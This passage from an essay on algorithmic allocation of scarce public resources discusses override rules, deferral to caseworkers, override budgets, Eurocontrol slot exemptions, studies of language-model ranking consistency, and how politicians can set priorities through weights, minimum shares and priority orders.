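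This reply is convincing where the agency soon learns about its mistakes. A medicine shortage, for example, shows up within weeks if clinics record the patients they turn away. The reply is much weaker where the agency never learns what happened to the people it refused. An agency that never departs from its algorithm also cannot tell how low-ranked claimants would have done with help, unless it follows them up or helps some of them at random. Delay weakens the reply too. If a system misjudges two people a week and the agency takes six months to notice, the correction comes too late for about 50 people.

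Coglianese and Lai accept limits of this kind. They advise against automation unless an agency has adequate resources, a precise goal, and plenty of data that fit the people the system will be used on. In a sudden disaster, data may be scarce and may not fit the people affected. When priorities are in dispute, the agency has no precise goal. By their criteria, the case for following the algorithm is strongest for routine allocations with a settled goal and visible results.

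### Whether general-purpose models strengthen the case

General-purpose AI models can read case notes and letters, so officials have less information that the model lacks, and fewer of their overrides should improve decisions. But the consistency argument also requires the model to treat like cases alike. Sunstein describes a bail algorithm as "not at all noisy" in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023). That description fits a fixed statistical model, which returns the same score for the same data, but a language model's answers can vary from one run to the next.

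In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two models rank households seeking help in St. Louis, using real assessments. They chose small models that could run on their own computers, which kept the records confidential. Each model judged pairs of households, and the researchers combined the answers into a ranking, then repeated the whole process. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, agreement between two rankings from the same model ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. Some of this instability may reflect sampling, because each ranking used only about 40% of the possible pairs. The rankings also had almost no relationship with the city's vulnerability scores. That doesn't prove the models wrong, because those scores barely predicted which families and young people received intensive housing help.

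Larger models, including GPT-4, were more consistent on an easier task with ten pairs of households, usually making the same choice each time they were given a pair. But when the models were given only predictions of who would become homeless again, GPT-3.5 tended to give the scarce long-term housing to the household at higher risk. The others tended to favour the household at lower risk, so a city could reverse its housing policy just by switching models.

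*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) measures two kinds of consistency. The first is consistency within a run, which fails when a model puts Ann before Ben, Ben before Cara, and Cara before Ann. The score is 1 − (circles found ÷ maximum possible). For 30 households the maximum is 1,120, so 280 circles would give a score of 0.75. The second is consistency between runs, because a model could score a perfect 1 and still produce a very different order the next time. The study tested three small models on three sets of homelessness records and one of emergency patients. On all four, Llama's rankings were the most consistent within a run and Qwen's were the most stable between runs. Neither measure can detect a bias that a model applies consistently.

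*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and AI models chose between two patients in the same simplified kidney allocation cases. The models were more consistent, with minority answers making up between 0.2% and 6% of each model's responses, compared with 17% of people's. They usually agreed with people when one patient had the stronger claim on every count, but in contested cases most models often favoured the patient most people had not chosen. Two DeepSeek models always picked the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking habits, while people sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they could, although a lottery is a reasonable way to settle equal claims.

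The human majority isn't necessarily right, and these invented choices leave out most of what matters in real transplant decisions. But the results show that a model can pass a test of consistency while applying priorities that nobody at the agency chose. Training on human choices helped only partly. Training one model on 3,960 decisions by 132 people raised its accuracy in predicting that group's choices from 58% to 77%. Models trained on data that included coin flips learned to express indecision, but mostly in the wrong cases.

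All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be more consistent. An agency could use a model to extract facts from a claimant's file and leave the ranking to a published formula, which would keep the formula's consistency while reducing the number of relevant facts it misses. More capable models therefore strengthen the case for fewer overrides where officials' main advantage was reading the file, but much less where people disagree about whether a patient's age should count for more than the children who depend on her.

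## The case for people deciding only selected exceptions

Supporters of a middle view would let the algorithm settle routine cases and send the others to people with the time and power to decide them properly. The two alternatives, having a person decide every case and holding officials to the algorithm in almost every case, each apply one arrangement to the whole caseload.

The main argument for having people decide only selected exceptions is that officials' attention is limited too. Sierra Leone's medicine plan contained up to 38,000 amounts, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about 630 hours. If a filter picked out 2% of them, she could spend ten minutes on each of those 760, phone some of the clinics in that time, and finish in about 127 hours. But the other 98% would take effect without anyone reading them. Whether this approach works therefore depends on how an agency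 picks the cases and what happens to a case while it waits for a person.

### What happens if nobody responds

Under management by exception, the algorithm's plan takes effect unless someone stops it, whereas management by consent requires someone to approve it first. An official can refuse the plan under either arrangement, but the outcomes differ if she doesn't respond. If the dispatcher in the airlift example misses the message about tonight's plan, the aircraft leaves with 100 city pallets under management by exception and stays on the ground under management by consent.

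The choice depends on whether a bad plan or a late one does more damage. Requiring consent suits decisions that are hard to undo, such as who gets a donor organ. But waiting for consent can waste capacity that can't be saved for later, such as tonight's empty pallet places.

European air traffic management uses something close to both. Eurocontrol, which manages the flow of flights across the continent, restricts traffic when an airport or a stretch of airspace can't handle all the flights due to use it. *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) describes its largely automatic system for allocating take-off slots. A limit of 28 flights an hour for four hours gives 112 slots, roughly two minutes apart. The software works out a take-off time for each flight, starting from the order in which flights are due at the congested point, although some get a higher priority.

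Every minute, the software also looks for better slots for flights that already have one. By default, a new time applies at once, without the airline's approval. An airline can choose to receive a proposal instead, which lapses if the airline doesn't answer within a set time. The default isn't quite management by exception, because the airline can't object before the new time applies.

Eurocontrol can also vary the arrangement according to what is at stake. For some restrictions, staff set a delay threshold. A flight delayed no longer than the threshold gets its slot automatically. If the delay is longer, the airline has 20 minutes to accept the new time. Otherwise the flight stays suspended and other flights can use the slot. A relief agency could similarly let small changes to a delivery plan run automatically but hold back any change that would leave a district below its minimum. The deadline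 matters as much as the threshold, because nobody else can use capacity held for an undecided case.

### Categories fixed in advance

The simplest way to select exceptions is to list them before any case arises. European countries do this for flights that can skip the slot system. In Spain, ENAIRE's *Procedure for ATFM Exemptions* exempts flights carrying heads of state, search and rescue flights, life-critical medical evacuations and firefighting flights. For these flights, the operator enters a code in the flight plan and needs no other paperwork. Other urgent medical flights, humanitarian flights and critical vaccine deliveries need a form and a certificate or authorisation, normally 24 hours before departure. If the nature of the flight makes that impossible, the operator can send the documents up to 72 hours afterwards.

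The exemption counts as granted once the operator has supplied the documents, without approval from anyone at ENAIRE, which runs Spain's air navigation. Spain's aviation safety agency receives a monthly list of flights that used the special exemption code and can demand proof of urgency up to 36 months after a flight. Judgment therefore rests with the people who wrote the list of exemptions, the doctor who signed the certificate, and perhaps an inspector long after the flight.

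Fixed categories are quick to apply, and people can debate them before anyone knows who will benefit. Belgium's short list, in skeyes' *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*, limits the special code to flights where a delay could cause death or serious permanent injury, state missions that cannot accept any delay, and humanitarian missions. The Dutch air traffic control organisation, LVNL (2024), is unusually open in warning operators that an exempt flight on a restricted route will delay other flights or constrain air traffic control. It treats misuse of a code to avoid the restrictions as a serious breach, and can ask an operator to justify a flight up to six months afterwards.

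Lists of exemptions fail when they omit something important. Spain's entry for vaccines cites a decision by a European crisis body in January 2021, when Covid vaccines were just becoming available. Urgent cargo that nobody anticipated must wait for a similar update, unless an official has the power to exempt it. Lists also treat strong and weak cases alike, exempting a head of state whether she is flying to a peace conference or home for the weekend.

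A category can also be defined by a number. Airlines often ask Eurocontrol's helpdesk for earlier slots, and on a busy day staff can't study every request. With the duty operations manager's approval, a supervisor can then switch on a rule that automatically rejects requests from flights with short delays. The standard cut-off is ten minutes, or 120% of the local average delay, and requests from flights with longer delays go to a person. The cut-off applies whatever is on board, and Pierre specifies that the rule rejects even requests in the livestock category if the delay is too short.

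### Flags for uncertain or unusual cases

A flag can pick out cases that no list anticipated. The system sends a case to a person if an important entry is missing (as with the generator), the data look unlike the records used to build the model, or the prediction is uncertain.

Uncertainty matters only if it could change the decision. Suppose a city offers supported housing to households that its algorithm expects to gain at least 60 points on a wellbeing scale. The algorithm predicts a gain of 85 for the Ahmeds, give or take 15, and 62 for the Bakers, give or take 10. The Ahmeds' prediction is less certain, but even 70 would get them a place, so a review is unlikely to change anything. The Bakers' true figure could be anywhere from 52 to 72, and a phone call might settle whether they qualify.

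A close score alone is also a poor reason for review. If the Clarks score 60.5, give or take half a point, they are at the cut-off of 60. But the household that would replace them scores just under 60, so by the algorithm's measure, choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. An agency that flagged every close score would spend much of its staff time on households like the Clarks.

Flags don't catch mistakes an algorithm makes with high confidence, such as the equal scores of the two women competing for the last shelter bed. Claimants can point out such mistakes themselves, although Huq's worry about who knows how to appeal applies here too. An agency can also judge whether its filter is good enough by having people review a random sample of unflagged cases. If reviewers check 200 of them and find ten mistakes, the error rate among unflagged cases is probably between 3% and 9%.

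### Learning when to defer

When an algorithm is uncertain about a case, asking a person helps only if the person would do better. Learned deferral therefore compares how well each is likely to do. In a simple version, developers use past cases with known outcomes to estimate how often the algorithm and officials each make mistakes on each kind of case. The system then sends officials the cases in which they would reduce errors most.

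Suppose the algorithm is wrong in 40% of cases involving people leaving hospital, and caseworkers are wrong in 38%. For people reporting violence at home, the algorithm is wrong in 25% of cases and caseworkers in only 5%. A filter based on uncertainty would send caseworkers the hospital cases, because the algorithm is less reliable there, even though their review would lower the error rate by only 2 percentage points. Learned deferral would instead send them the violence cases, where their review would lower it by 20 percentage points.

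Staff time changes the order again. If a violence case takes an hour, and a half-hour review of a rent dispute cuts the chance of error from 30% to 15%, then two rent disputes remove 30 points of expected error in the time needed for one violence case. An agency can rank cases by

(*a* − *h*) × *c* / *m*,

where *a* and *h* are the chances that the algorithm and the human are wrong, *c* is the harm an error would do, and *m* is the number of minutes a review takes. Staff work down the list until they run out of time, and skip any case where the result is negative. If an error in a violence case does three times as much harm, those cases return to the top. Someone at the agency has to choose *c*, so learned deferral contains a judgment about priorities even though most of its numbers come from data.

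The estimates can be wrong because agencies often don't learn what happened to people they refused. They can also be wrong because officials' past error rates come from a normal mix of cases, while officials who see only hard cases may tire or lose skill. When the stock is fixed, there is another problem: a deferred case still competes with all the others. If the algorithm fills all ten beds at noon while three women wait for a caseworker, they lose their chance at a bed before anyone has considered them.

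The agency can avoid this by holding some capacity back. Eurocontrol does so for flights whose plans change after they have received a slot. If a restriction allows at least 20 flights an hour, its system reserves about 5% of the slots for them by default. Those slots become ordinary ones two and a quarter hours before the slot time. A shelter could keep one bed for deferred cases until 8 p.m. and then release it.

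A different design leaves every decision with the official but varies when she gets advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model a system that can recommend yes, recommend no, or make no recommendation. They divide the expected result into what would happen if the person always followed the advice and the gain or loss from her departures from it. They assume that advice never pushes anyone towards the opposite choice, so a designer needs to predict only what the person would do unaided and when she would follow a recommendation. If she is usually right about a certain kind of case and the algorithm is usually wrong, the system should make no recommendation in those cases.

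McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several recommendation algorithms. Participants did best with an algorithm designed for people who follow advice only when they are unsure, outperforming both unassisted participants and every algorithm alone. This result is unusual, since people with algorithmic help did best in only 16 of the 53 articles in a review that McLaughlin and Spiess cite.

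This result applies only partly to scarce resources. The model treats each applicant separately and doesn't limit the number of hires, so hiring one never takes a job from another. The result supports designing advice around the mistakes officials tend to make, but an agency with ten beds would still have to test whether better individual judgments produced a better allocation.

### A budget for overrides

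Deferral rations staff time. An agency can also ration overrides by giving an official a fixed number per week or year. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how the official should use them.

In their model, two households arrive in each period and there is one place to give. The default gives it to the worse-off household, but sometimes the other household would benefit more. If the worse-off household would gain 4 from the place and the other would gain 9, an override adds 5 to total welfare. If the figures are reversed, an override adds nothing. The gain from an override, written Δ, is therefore the other household's improvement minus the worse-off household's, or zero if the difference is negative.

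The official has *K* overrides to use over *T* periods. With *τ* periods left, counting the current one, and *k* overrides left, the highest total welfare she can expect is

*V*(*τ*, *k*) = *μ* + *pV*(*τ* − 1, *k*) + (1 − *p*) E[max{*V*(*τ* − 1, *k*), Δ + *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)}].

*μ* is the average welfare that the default produces in a period, which she gets whatever she does. With probability *p*, the default is the better choice and she keeps her overrides. Otherwise she either saves the override or collects Δ now and continues with one fewer, whichever is better. E is the average over the possible gains. *V* is zero when no periods remain, and *μ* times the number of periods left when no overrides remain.

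The best policy follows directly. She should override only if there is a gain and

Δ ≥ *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1).

The right-hand side is the value of having one more override for the remaining periods. She gives up this value each time she uses one.

Suppose a decision-maker can override the algorithm once in two periods, and half the time an override would gain nothing. In the last period she would use it for any gain at all, so saving it is worth the average gain, including the zeros. If the other gains are equally likely to be 2 or 10, that average is ½ × 0 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 10 = 3. In the first period, she should use the override for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2, so half of the positive gains justify using it then.

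Now suppose that nine out of ten positive gains are 1 and the tenth is 51. The average gain is still 3 (½ × 0 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 51), but now only a tenth of the positive gains justify an override in the first period. Following the threshold also helps more than it did before. An official who took the first positive gain would add 4.5 on average in both examples. If she followed the threshold, she would add 4.75 on average when the positive gains are 2 or 10, and 5.4 when they are 1 or 51.

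The threshold also depends on how many overrides she has left. With gains of 2 or 10 and three periods to go, the threshold is 4.75 if she has one override and 1.25 if she has two, so a gain of 2 justifies an override only if she has two left. An official who refuses a request early in the month and grants a weaker one on the last day may therefore be acting sensibly, though the person she refused may find that hard to accept.

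Pokharel and colleagues' main theorem is that, for any number of periods and overrides, the override rate depends on the shape of the distribution of household improvements and not on its scale. If every gain is 100 times larger, so that the positive gains are 200 or 1,000, the threshold rises to 300 and half of them still qualify. They write each household's improvement as *a* + *sX*, where *X* has a given distribution, *a* shifts it and *s* stretches it. Subtracting one household's improvement from the other's removes *a*, and *s* multiplies the gain and the threshold equally, so the override rate stays the same.

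An official with a fixed number of overrides should use them fairly steadily if most would bring similar gains, but save them if a few would bring enormous gains. High stakes alone therefore don't justify frequent overrides. In a two-period version of the problem, for one family of distributions of gains, the chance of an override in the first period fell from 32% to 20% as very large gains became more common.

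Nothing in the model justifies capping overrides. Its official sees every gain correctly and never makes a harmful override, so a higher cap can only help. The reason for a cap has to come from something the model leaves out, such as officials' mistakes or the cost of supervising them. A cap mostly removes weak overrides if officials can tell which of their cases are strong. Otherwise it removes good and bad overrides alike, and an agency might do better to screen overrides by predicted quality. Every override in the model also takes a place from the worse-off household. Whether a higher total justifies that is a dispute about the goal, and a cap only limits how often the dispute arises.

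Eurocontrol limits how many exceptions airlines can request as critical, instead of how many officials can grant. An airline can mark helpdesk requests as critical for 5% of its flights affected by restrictions, with a minimum of one flight and a maximum of 20. A critical request bypasses the automatic rejection rules and goes to a coordinator, who makes the final decision. Staff first look for an earlier slot that doesn't penalise other flights. If the change would cause an overload, they must consult the local flow managers before making it.

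An airline knows better than Eurocontrol which delay would wreck its schedule, and a limited supply of marks encourages it to report honestly by saving them for the flights that matter most. The method works because airlines make many requests and can trade one against another, whereas a woman who needs a shelter bed only once has no reason to save her mark for later.

### How caseworkers in St. Louis used discretion

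Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers relied on their own judgment, so the researchers had to reconstruct a default. They used 34 facts about each household to train a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, and allowed it at most four questions per household. They treated the tree's prediction as the default and any other placement as an override.

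This baseline is rough. If caseworkers consistently followed a practice too subtle for four questions to capture, the analysis would count it as a series of overrides. However, the main estimates stayed within their original margins of error when the researchers varied the tree's depth from two to six.

Overrides varied with capacity, which the researchers measured by counting the households that had left each type of housing in the previous week. A rise of one standard deviation in departures from transitional housing, or 4.4 households, was associated with 19% lower odds that a caseworker would move a household down from transitional housing to shelter. The odds of moving one up were 10% higher, but that estimate was only marginally significant. When departures from shelters rose by one standard deviation, or 5.7 households, the odds of moving a household down were 16% higher and the odds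 of moving one up were 16% lower.

These effects are modest. If caseworkers had been moving 20% of eligible households down, a 19% fall in the odds would reduce that to about 17%. The pattern fits the threshold rule, because an override has less of a downside when places are available. It also fits the simpler idea that officials are more generous when they have more to give. The researchers treat the pattern only as a consistency check.

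The calendar results are harder to interpret. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24% lower at weekends. They were 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins. The model predicts that caseworkers will use overrides early when the possible gains are fairly similar. But fewer staff work at weekends, and households that wait until Monday may arrive in worse shape, which could raise Monday's override rate even if caseworkers weren't budgeting their overrides. Pokharel and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations with their data, and offer the calendar patterns only as a description. The records also don't include how much each household gained, so they can't be used to judge whether caseworkers used their discretion well.

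### What the decision screen should show

Most decision tools tell officials which cases need attention. Pokharel and colleagues recommend that tools also help officials decide when to use a scarce override. That takes more than a score and a button. For the generator request, the dispatcher's screen might look like this:

| Item | Generator request |
|---|---|
| Default allocation | All 100 places go to the city, for 10,000 people |
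| Missing or doubtful data | No figure for people served by the generator; city survey is three months old |
| Displacement | 5 city pallets for 500 people, delayed until tomorrow's flight |
| Remaining budget | 2 overrides for the next 6 flights |
| Reason for override | Missing fact, wrong prediction, changed conditions or disagreement with the goal, with a short note |

The line on missing data should specify what is missing so that the dispatcher knows whom to call. A general warning that the data may be incomplete would appear on every screen, and she would soon stop reading it. The system can also collect facts from claimants. Eurocontrol lets airlines enter the earliest time a flight could actually leave, which helps staff find a slot the flight can use.

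Displacement is the line most likely to change a decision, because the dispatcher has heard only one side. Eurocontrol's staff have a display that lets them test other times for a flight, in steps of one or five minutes, and see the effect on other restrictions and on traffic elsewhere before they move it. If the effect is bad, they must contact the relevant local flow managers. This gives the people responsible for the affected traffic a say before the change, which the Green Sheet procedure for US military cargo doesn't appear to do.

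Whether two remaining overrides are enough for six flights depends on how often a stronger request comes up. An agency with good records could also tell the dispatcher that on four of the last 20 flights, someone asked for a place that would have helped at least 1,000 more people. She could then compare the generator with what she might have to refuse later in the week.

The agency can still use the reason field after the flight has left. If ten dispatchers report the same missing fact, the agency can add it to the data. The list of reasons should include "disagreement with the goal", even if that doesn't entitle a dispatcher to an override, so that she doesn't have to disguise her objection. The agency can send those entries to whoever sets the goal.

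For larger plans, a screen could compare whole alternatives. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) describes such a trial at US Marine Corps Forces, Pacific. To find out whether a unit has what it needs, a planner currently searches several databases and builds a spreadsheet, and gathering the data can take several days. The command is testing whether a tool called Manifest can produce competing courses of action within hours, each with its estimated effects on readiness, cost and operational risk. A planner could then see the trade-offs between plans. The vendor, Tagup, reports that the tool cut purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25%. The article doesn't identify who would approve a plan or who could depart from it, so the trial illustrates what to display but not how to divide authority.

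### Who may grant which exception

Eurocontrol divides authority over flight slots between software and several levels of staff. Software rejects duplicate requests and requests that break fixed conditions. Helpdesk staff handle ordinary requests from airlines but must pass critical ones to colleagues who can coordinate with control towers and local flow managers. Two flights may swap slots, up to three times per flight. Further swaps require a critical event, a request from a local flow manager and the operations manager's approval. Nobody on shift can permanently change how early an airline may ask for a better slot, because that requires a published instruction.

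Other agencies could use a similar ladder, requiring more authority for an exception as the displacement becomes larger, more permanent or further from the official's own area. A dispatcher could grant an exception from her own budget if it delays other cargo on her route by a day. The generator would qualify if the city's pallets can fly the next day. If the places would come from another district, a supervisor responsible for both districts should decide, since he or she can hear from each side. If the loss may be final, as with a hospital bed, a second clinician should agree whenever there is time.

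An exception that breaks a constraint needs approval from someone more senior. If the agency has guaranteed the valley ten places, a dispatcher shouldn't be able to take one of them for the generator, however good her reasons. The Panama Canal Authority applies the same principle to its caps on large ships.

Ministers are best placed to decide questions about whole groups, such as whether remote districts should have a guaranteed minimum, but they should not usually decide single cases, because they hear from the people who know how to reach them. A minister who gets one patient moved up a waiting list has used the office's influence without setting a policy that others could rely on. In a national emergency, a minister may still have to choose which city gets the only aircraft. The record should then show the reason and the displaced claimants, as it would for a dispatcher.

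Repeated exceptions should also go to the people who set the algorithm's goals and constraints. If dispatchers have sent a generator on five flights in a row, those people should decide whether power equipment needs its own entry in the data or its own share of the aircraft.

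## The case for political control of goals and priorities

Supporters of political control think the most important human decisions come before any individual case: whether to use an algorithm at all, what goal to give it, and how much one group's claim should count against another's. They want elected politicians or the affected public to make these decisions, and they care less about who can override the result in a particular case. If dispatchers have already sent five generators, for example, they have been making policy one flight at a time, and supporters think someone should have settled that policy before the first flight.

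*The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, by the economist Maximilian Kasy (2026), defends a broad version of this view. Kasy argues that most controversial AI systems do what their owners intended, and that people object to the goal itself. Automated decisions produce winners and losers, so the crucial question is who chooses the objective. In his account, that choice now belongs to whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy. Kasy wants the people affected to have a say, and more often than at a national election every four years. A randomly chosen panel, like a jury, could meet regularly, study an issue and decide it. Under liquid democracy, another option, everyone could vote on an issue or pass their vote to someone they trust.

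Kasy's examples are mostly companies, police forces and armies. A public agency that distributes medicines already answers to a government, at least formally, and many of its problems come from missing records and poor forecasts, as in Sierra Leone. But even with perfect data, someone would still have to decide whether the remote valley in the airlift example should get anything.

Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's book, agrees that informed citizens can understand the questions that matter: what the system maximises, what data it uses, and which options it chooses from. Autor also expects many readers to be uncomfortable with Kasy's remedies, which include redistributing control over AI objectives.

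### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2021) makes the fullest argument for deciding early. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found three kinds. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others stress that officials have discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. The rest require "meaningful" human involvement, so that a quick signature isn't enough.

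Green's first criticism is that all three assume people can supervise an algorithm effectively, when the evidence suggests they can't. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who barely looks at the file. Officials' discretion helps, and their involvement is meaningful, only if they can tell good advice from bad. Explanations may not give them that ability. In a later article, *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks*, Green (2025) warns that explaining an algorithm's advice tends to make people trust it more, even when it is wrong.

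His second criticism is that if overseers can't catch the errors, a promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. It gives the public a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. Suppose a council wants to buy the shelter intake form that has no question about abuse. When critics object, the council replies that caseworkers can always override the score, and it buys the form unchanged. When a woman is sent back to a violent man, the council blames the caseworker who accepted the score and keeps using the form.

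Green would replace this reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why the decision should involve an algorithm, and show that empirical evidence supports any human oversight it proposes. The justification would then have to pass a public, democratic review before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

The council in the example would have to test its caseworkers rather than just cite them as a safeguard. It would have them use the form on a set of cases, including some the form scores wrongly, and publish how many of those errors they caught. If they caught few, the council could add the missing question, keep the decision with caseworkers or drop the purchase. The elected members would then vote after seeing the results.

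In his 2025 article, Green asks for evidence that a tool is reliable for its purpose, that workers find it useful and that it improves their decisions. He describes a child maltreatment screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Caseworkers there put children's immediate safety first, but the tool predicted safety over two years, and the caseworkers often ignored it. A more accurate two-year forecast would still not have addressed their priority. Somebody had to choose the period before the tool was used, and Green wants agencies to defend such choices in advance. He also wants governments to reconsider efficiency as the reason for adopting AI, because he thinks that in practice it generally means austerity.

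### Cases that nobody foresaw

One objection is that approval in advance can't cover every case. A council debating an airlift formula wouldn't think to ask about a generator for the waterworks or a bridge that reopens overnight. Advance approval could also make such cases harder to handle, because a dispatcher who departs from a formula that elected officials approved would seem to be defying the voters.

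Green's partial answer is that people should keep the decisions that require a lot of discretion, so that the most unpredictable kinds of case never go to an algorithm. Green would also have agencies keep monitoring the algorithms they adopt. Reserving decisions for people works well for a task such as deciding whether a child is safe at home, which clearly requires judgment. It works less well for the airlift, where the request for the generator arrives among requests that are nearly all routine. Monitoring would reveal that dispatchers keep facing the same problem, but only after several flights.

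The approving body could fill most of this gap by voting on the exceptions along with the goal. It could decide who may depart from the plan, on what grounds, and who may lose out as a result. It could also set a date to review the record. It would still need a quick way to change the rules. The Panama Canal Authority could rewrite its slot rules in August 2026 and revise them again soon afterwards, but a legislature would probably have taken longer.

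Democratic approval also doesn't guarantee that the valley will do well. The city's request covers 10,000 people and the valley's covers 2,400. If everyone voted for their own side, the valley would lose, and a panel drawn at random from the people in need would have about four city members for each one from the valley. Supporters of political control can reply that the valley would at least lose in public, with a chance to argue. A group that expects to lose every vote may find little comfort in that, and may prefer a guarantee that a simple majority can't remove.

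### The frontier and the trouble with weights

To approve a goal, politicians need to see what it would do. Suppose *v* is the number of places on the airlift that go to the valley, from 0 to 40. A city pallet serves 100 people and a valley pallet serves 60, so the total number of people served is

100 × (100 − *v*) + 60*v* = 10,000 − 40*v*.

Five of the possible plans look like this:

| Valley pallets | City people served | Valley people served | Total |
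|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 600 | 9,600 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1,200 | 9,200 |
| 30 | 7,000 | 1,800 | 8,800 |
| 40 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 8,400 |

These plans all lie on the trade-off frontier, the set of allocations in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. A plan with 60 pallets for the city and 20 for the valley is not on the frontier, because it leaves 20 places empty, and filling them could serve 2,000 more people in the city. Planners can reject that plan without consulting anyone. But choosing among the plans in the table requires a view about how much the valley matters.

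One way to express that view is to give valley residents a weight, *w*, in the objective. The algorithm then maximises

100 × (100 − *v*) + 60*wv*,

and each place moved to the valley changes the score by 60*w* − 100. That is negative if *w* is below 5/3 and positive if it is above. At a weight of 1.6, each move costs 4 points, so the valley gets nothing. At 1.7, each move gains 2 points, so the valley gets all 40 pallets. At exactly 5/3, every split scores the same and the software's choice is arbitrary.

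A minister who thinks that 20 pallets would be fair can't get that result by choosing a weight. She might also raise the weight from 1.6 to 1.7, thinking this is a small concession, and move 40 pallets.

The jump is this extreme because every valley pallet serves the same number of people. Suppose instead that the first 20 valley pallets would go to larger villages and serve 80 people each, while the next 20 would serve 40 each. The first 20 would fly once the weight passed 1.25, and the rest only once it passed 2.5. Any weight in between would give the valley 20 pallets. Weights can produce compromises when the benefit of each additional pallet declines, although in this example no weight would make 10 or 30 pallets the only best plan.

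### Minimum shares

The minister can get what she wants directly by setting a minimum share. She requires at least 20 pallets for the valley and lets the algorithm maximise the number of people served within that limit. The algorithm then sends 20 pallets to the valley and 80 to the city, which serves 9,200 people.

This works for more than the airlift. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, sets out the general theorem that optimising one goal and choosing suitable limits for the others can reach any plan on the frontier. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, adds that it is easier to trace the frontier by moving the limits than by gradually changing weights.

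Minimums can also be so demanding that no plan satisfies them all, as *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) warns. A politician who promises 70 places to the city and 40 to the valley may sound reasonable to each audience, but has promised 110 places on an aircraft that holds 100. The software will find no solution, and someone will then have to decide which promise to break.

A guaranteed minimum for a group also needs a rule for any part the group doesn't use. *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020) examines a plan to reserve 20% or 40% of Covid vaccines for people in highly disadvantaged areas. Once everyone in those areas had a vaccine, any doses left in the reserve would go to other people under the ordinary priority system, so the guarantee would not waste doses.

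With reserves of this kind, some people qualify both for a reserved dose and through the ordinary ranking. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) warns that a reserve can have unintended effects if officials overlook these people. Suppose there are 100 doses, with 20 reserved for disadvantaged areas, and 30 of the 100 people at the top of the ordinary ranking live in such areas. If officials hand out the reserved doses first, they go to the 20 highest-ranked people from those areas. The other 80 doses go to the rest of the top 100, so the same people get vaccinated as without any reserve.

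Now suppose officials hand out the 80 ordinary doses first, and 24 go to people from disadvantaged areas. The 20 reserved doses then go to the next people from those areas, bringing their total to 44. The vaccine proposal used this second order. A politician could announce a 20% reserve under either order, so she needs to know which one she is approving.

### Strict priority orders

A politician has to specify even less under a strict priority order. She says who comes first, and the algorithm serves that group fully before moving to the next. If the valley comes first, it gets its 40 pallets and the city gets the other 60, whereas if the city comes first, it gets all 100. She never has to say how many city residents may go without for the sake of one person in the valley, because the order implies that any number may.

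That makes a priority order easy to announce but hard to combine with other aims. *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* reports that many medical rationing guidelines have difficulty including several ethical criteria for this reason. A single list can put either health workers or disadvantaged areas first, but it has no natural way to give each a share of the supply. A reserve can give each a share because each part of the stock can have its own list.

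In humanitarian logistics, the people who set priorities are already separate from those who apply them, though not necessarily with an algorithm. The Logistics Cluster, a network led by WFP, helps relief organisations share transport and storage. Under its guidance (Logistics Cluster, 2024), it allocates shared services by criteria from national authorities, the Humanitarian Country Team (a forum of senior aid officials in the country), or both.

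In Lebanon, the Logistics Cluster offers 1,500 pallet positions in Beirut, 200 in Zahle, and space on convoys. According to its *Lebanon Standard Operating Procedures Common Services* (2026), staff follow priorities set by the Inter-Cluster Coordination Group, with lifesaving and emergency work first as a guiding principle. They also consider some requests case by case, such as storage for longer than three weeks, oversized cargo and hazardous goods. The procedures don't rank one lifesaving request against another, so if two compete for the last pallet position, the choice may still fall to the staff unless the coordination group has dealt with it elsewhere. The arrangement keeps priority-setting away from the warehouse, but supporters of democratic control would want more, because the coordination group is unelected.

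### The price of a constraint

Whoever sets a minimum should know how much it lowers the total. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) defines the "price of fairness" as the share of the maximum total lost under a fair solution. Guaranteeing the valley 20 pallets lowers the total from 10,000 to 9,200, a price of 8%. Guaranteeing 40 raises the price to 16%. Similarly, a policy for allocating donated kidneys that reduces inequities between patients may save fewer years of life overall.

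The other measure is the "price of equity", which *On the Equity-Efficiency Trade-off in Food-Bank Network Operations* (2021) defines as the efficiency an organisation must give up for one more unit of equity. On the airlift, that is 40 people per pallet. Five city residents go without for every three valley residents served. That ratio, 5/3, is also the weight at which the whole plan tipped.

The minister who stops at 20 pallets accepts that trade-off for the first 20 and refuses it for the next. Her choice is consistent, since she may care a great deal that the valley gets something and much less about whether it gets everything it asked for. A single weight can't express that preference, because under it the last valley resident counts exactly as much as the first.

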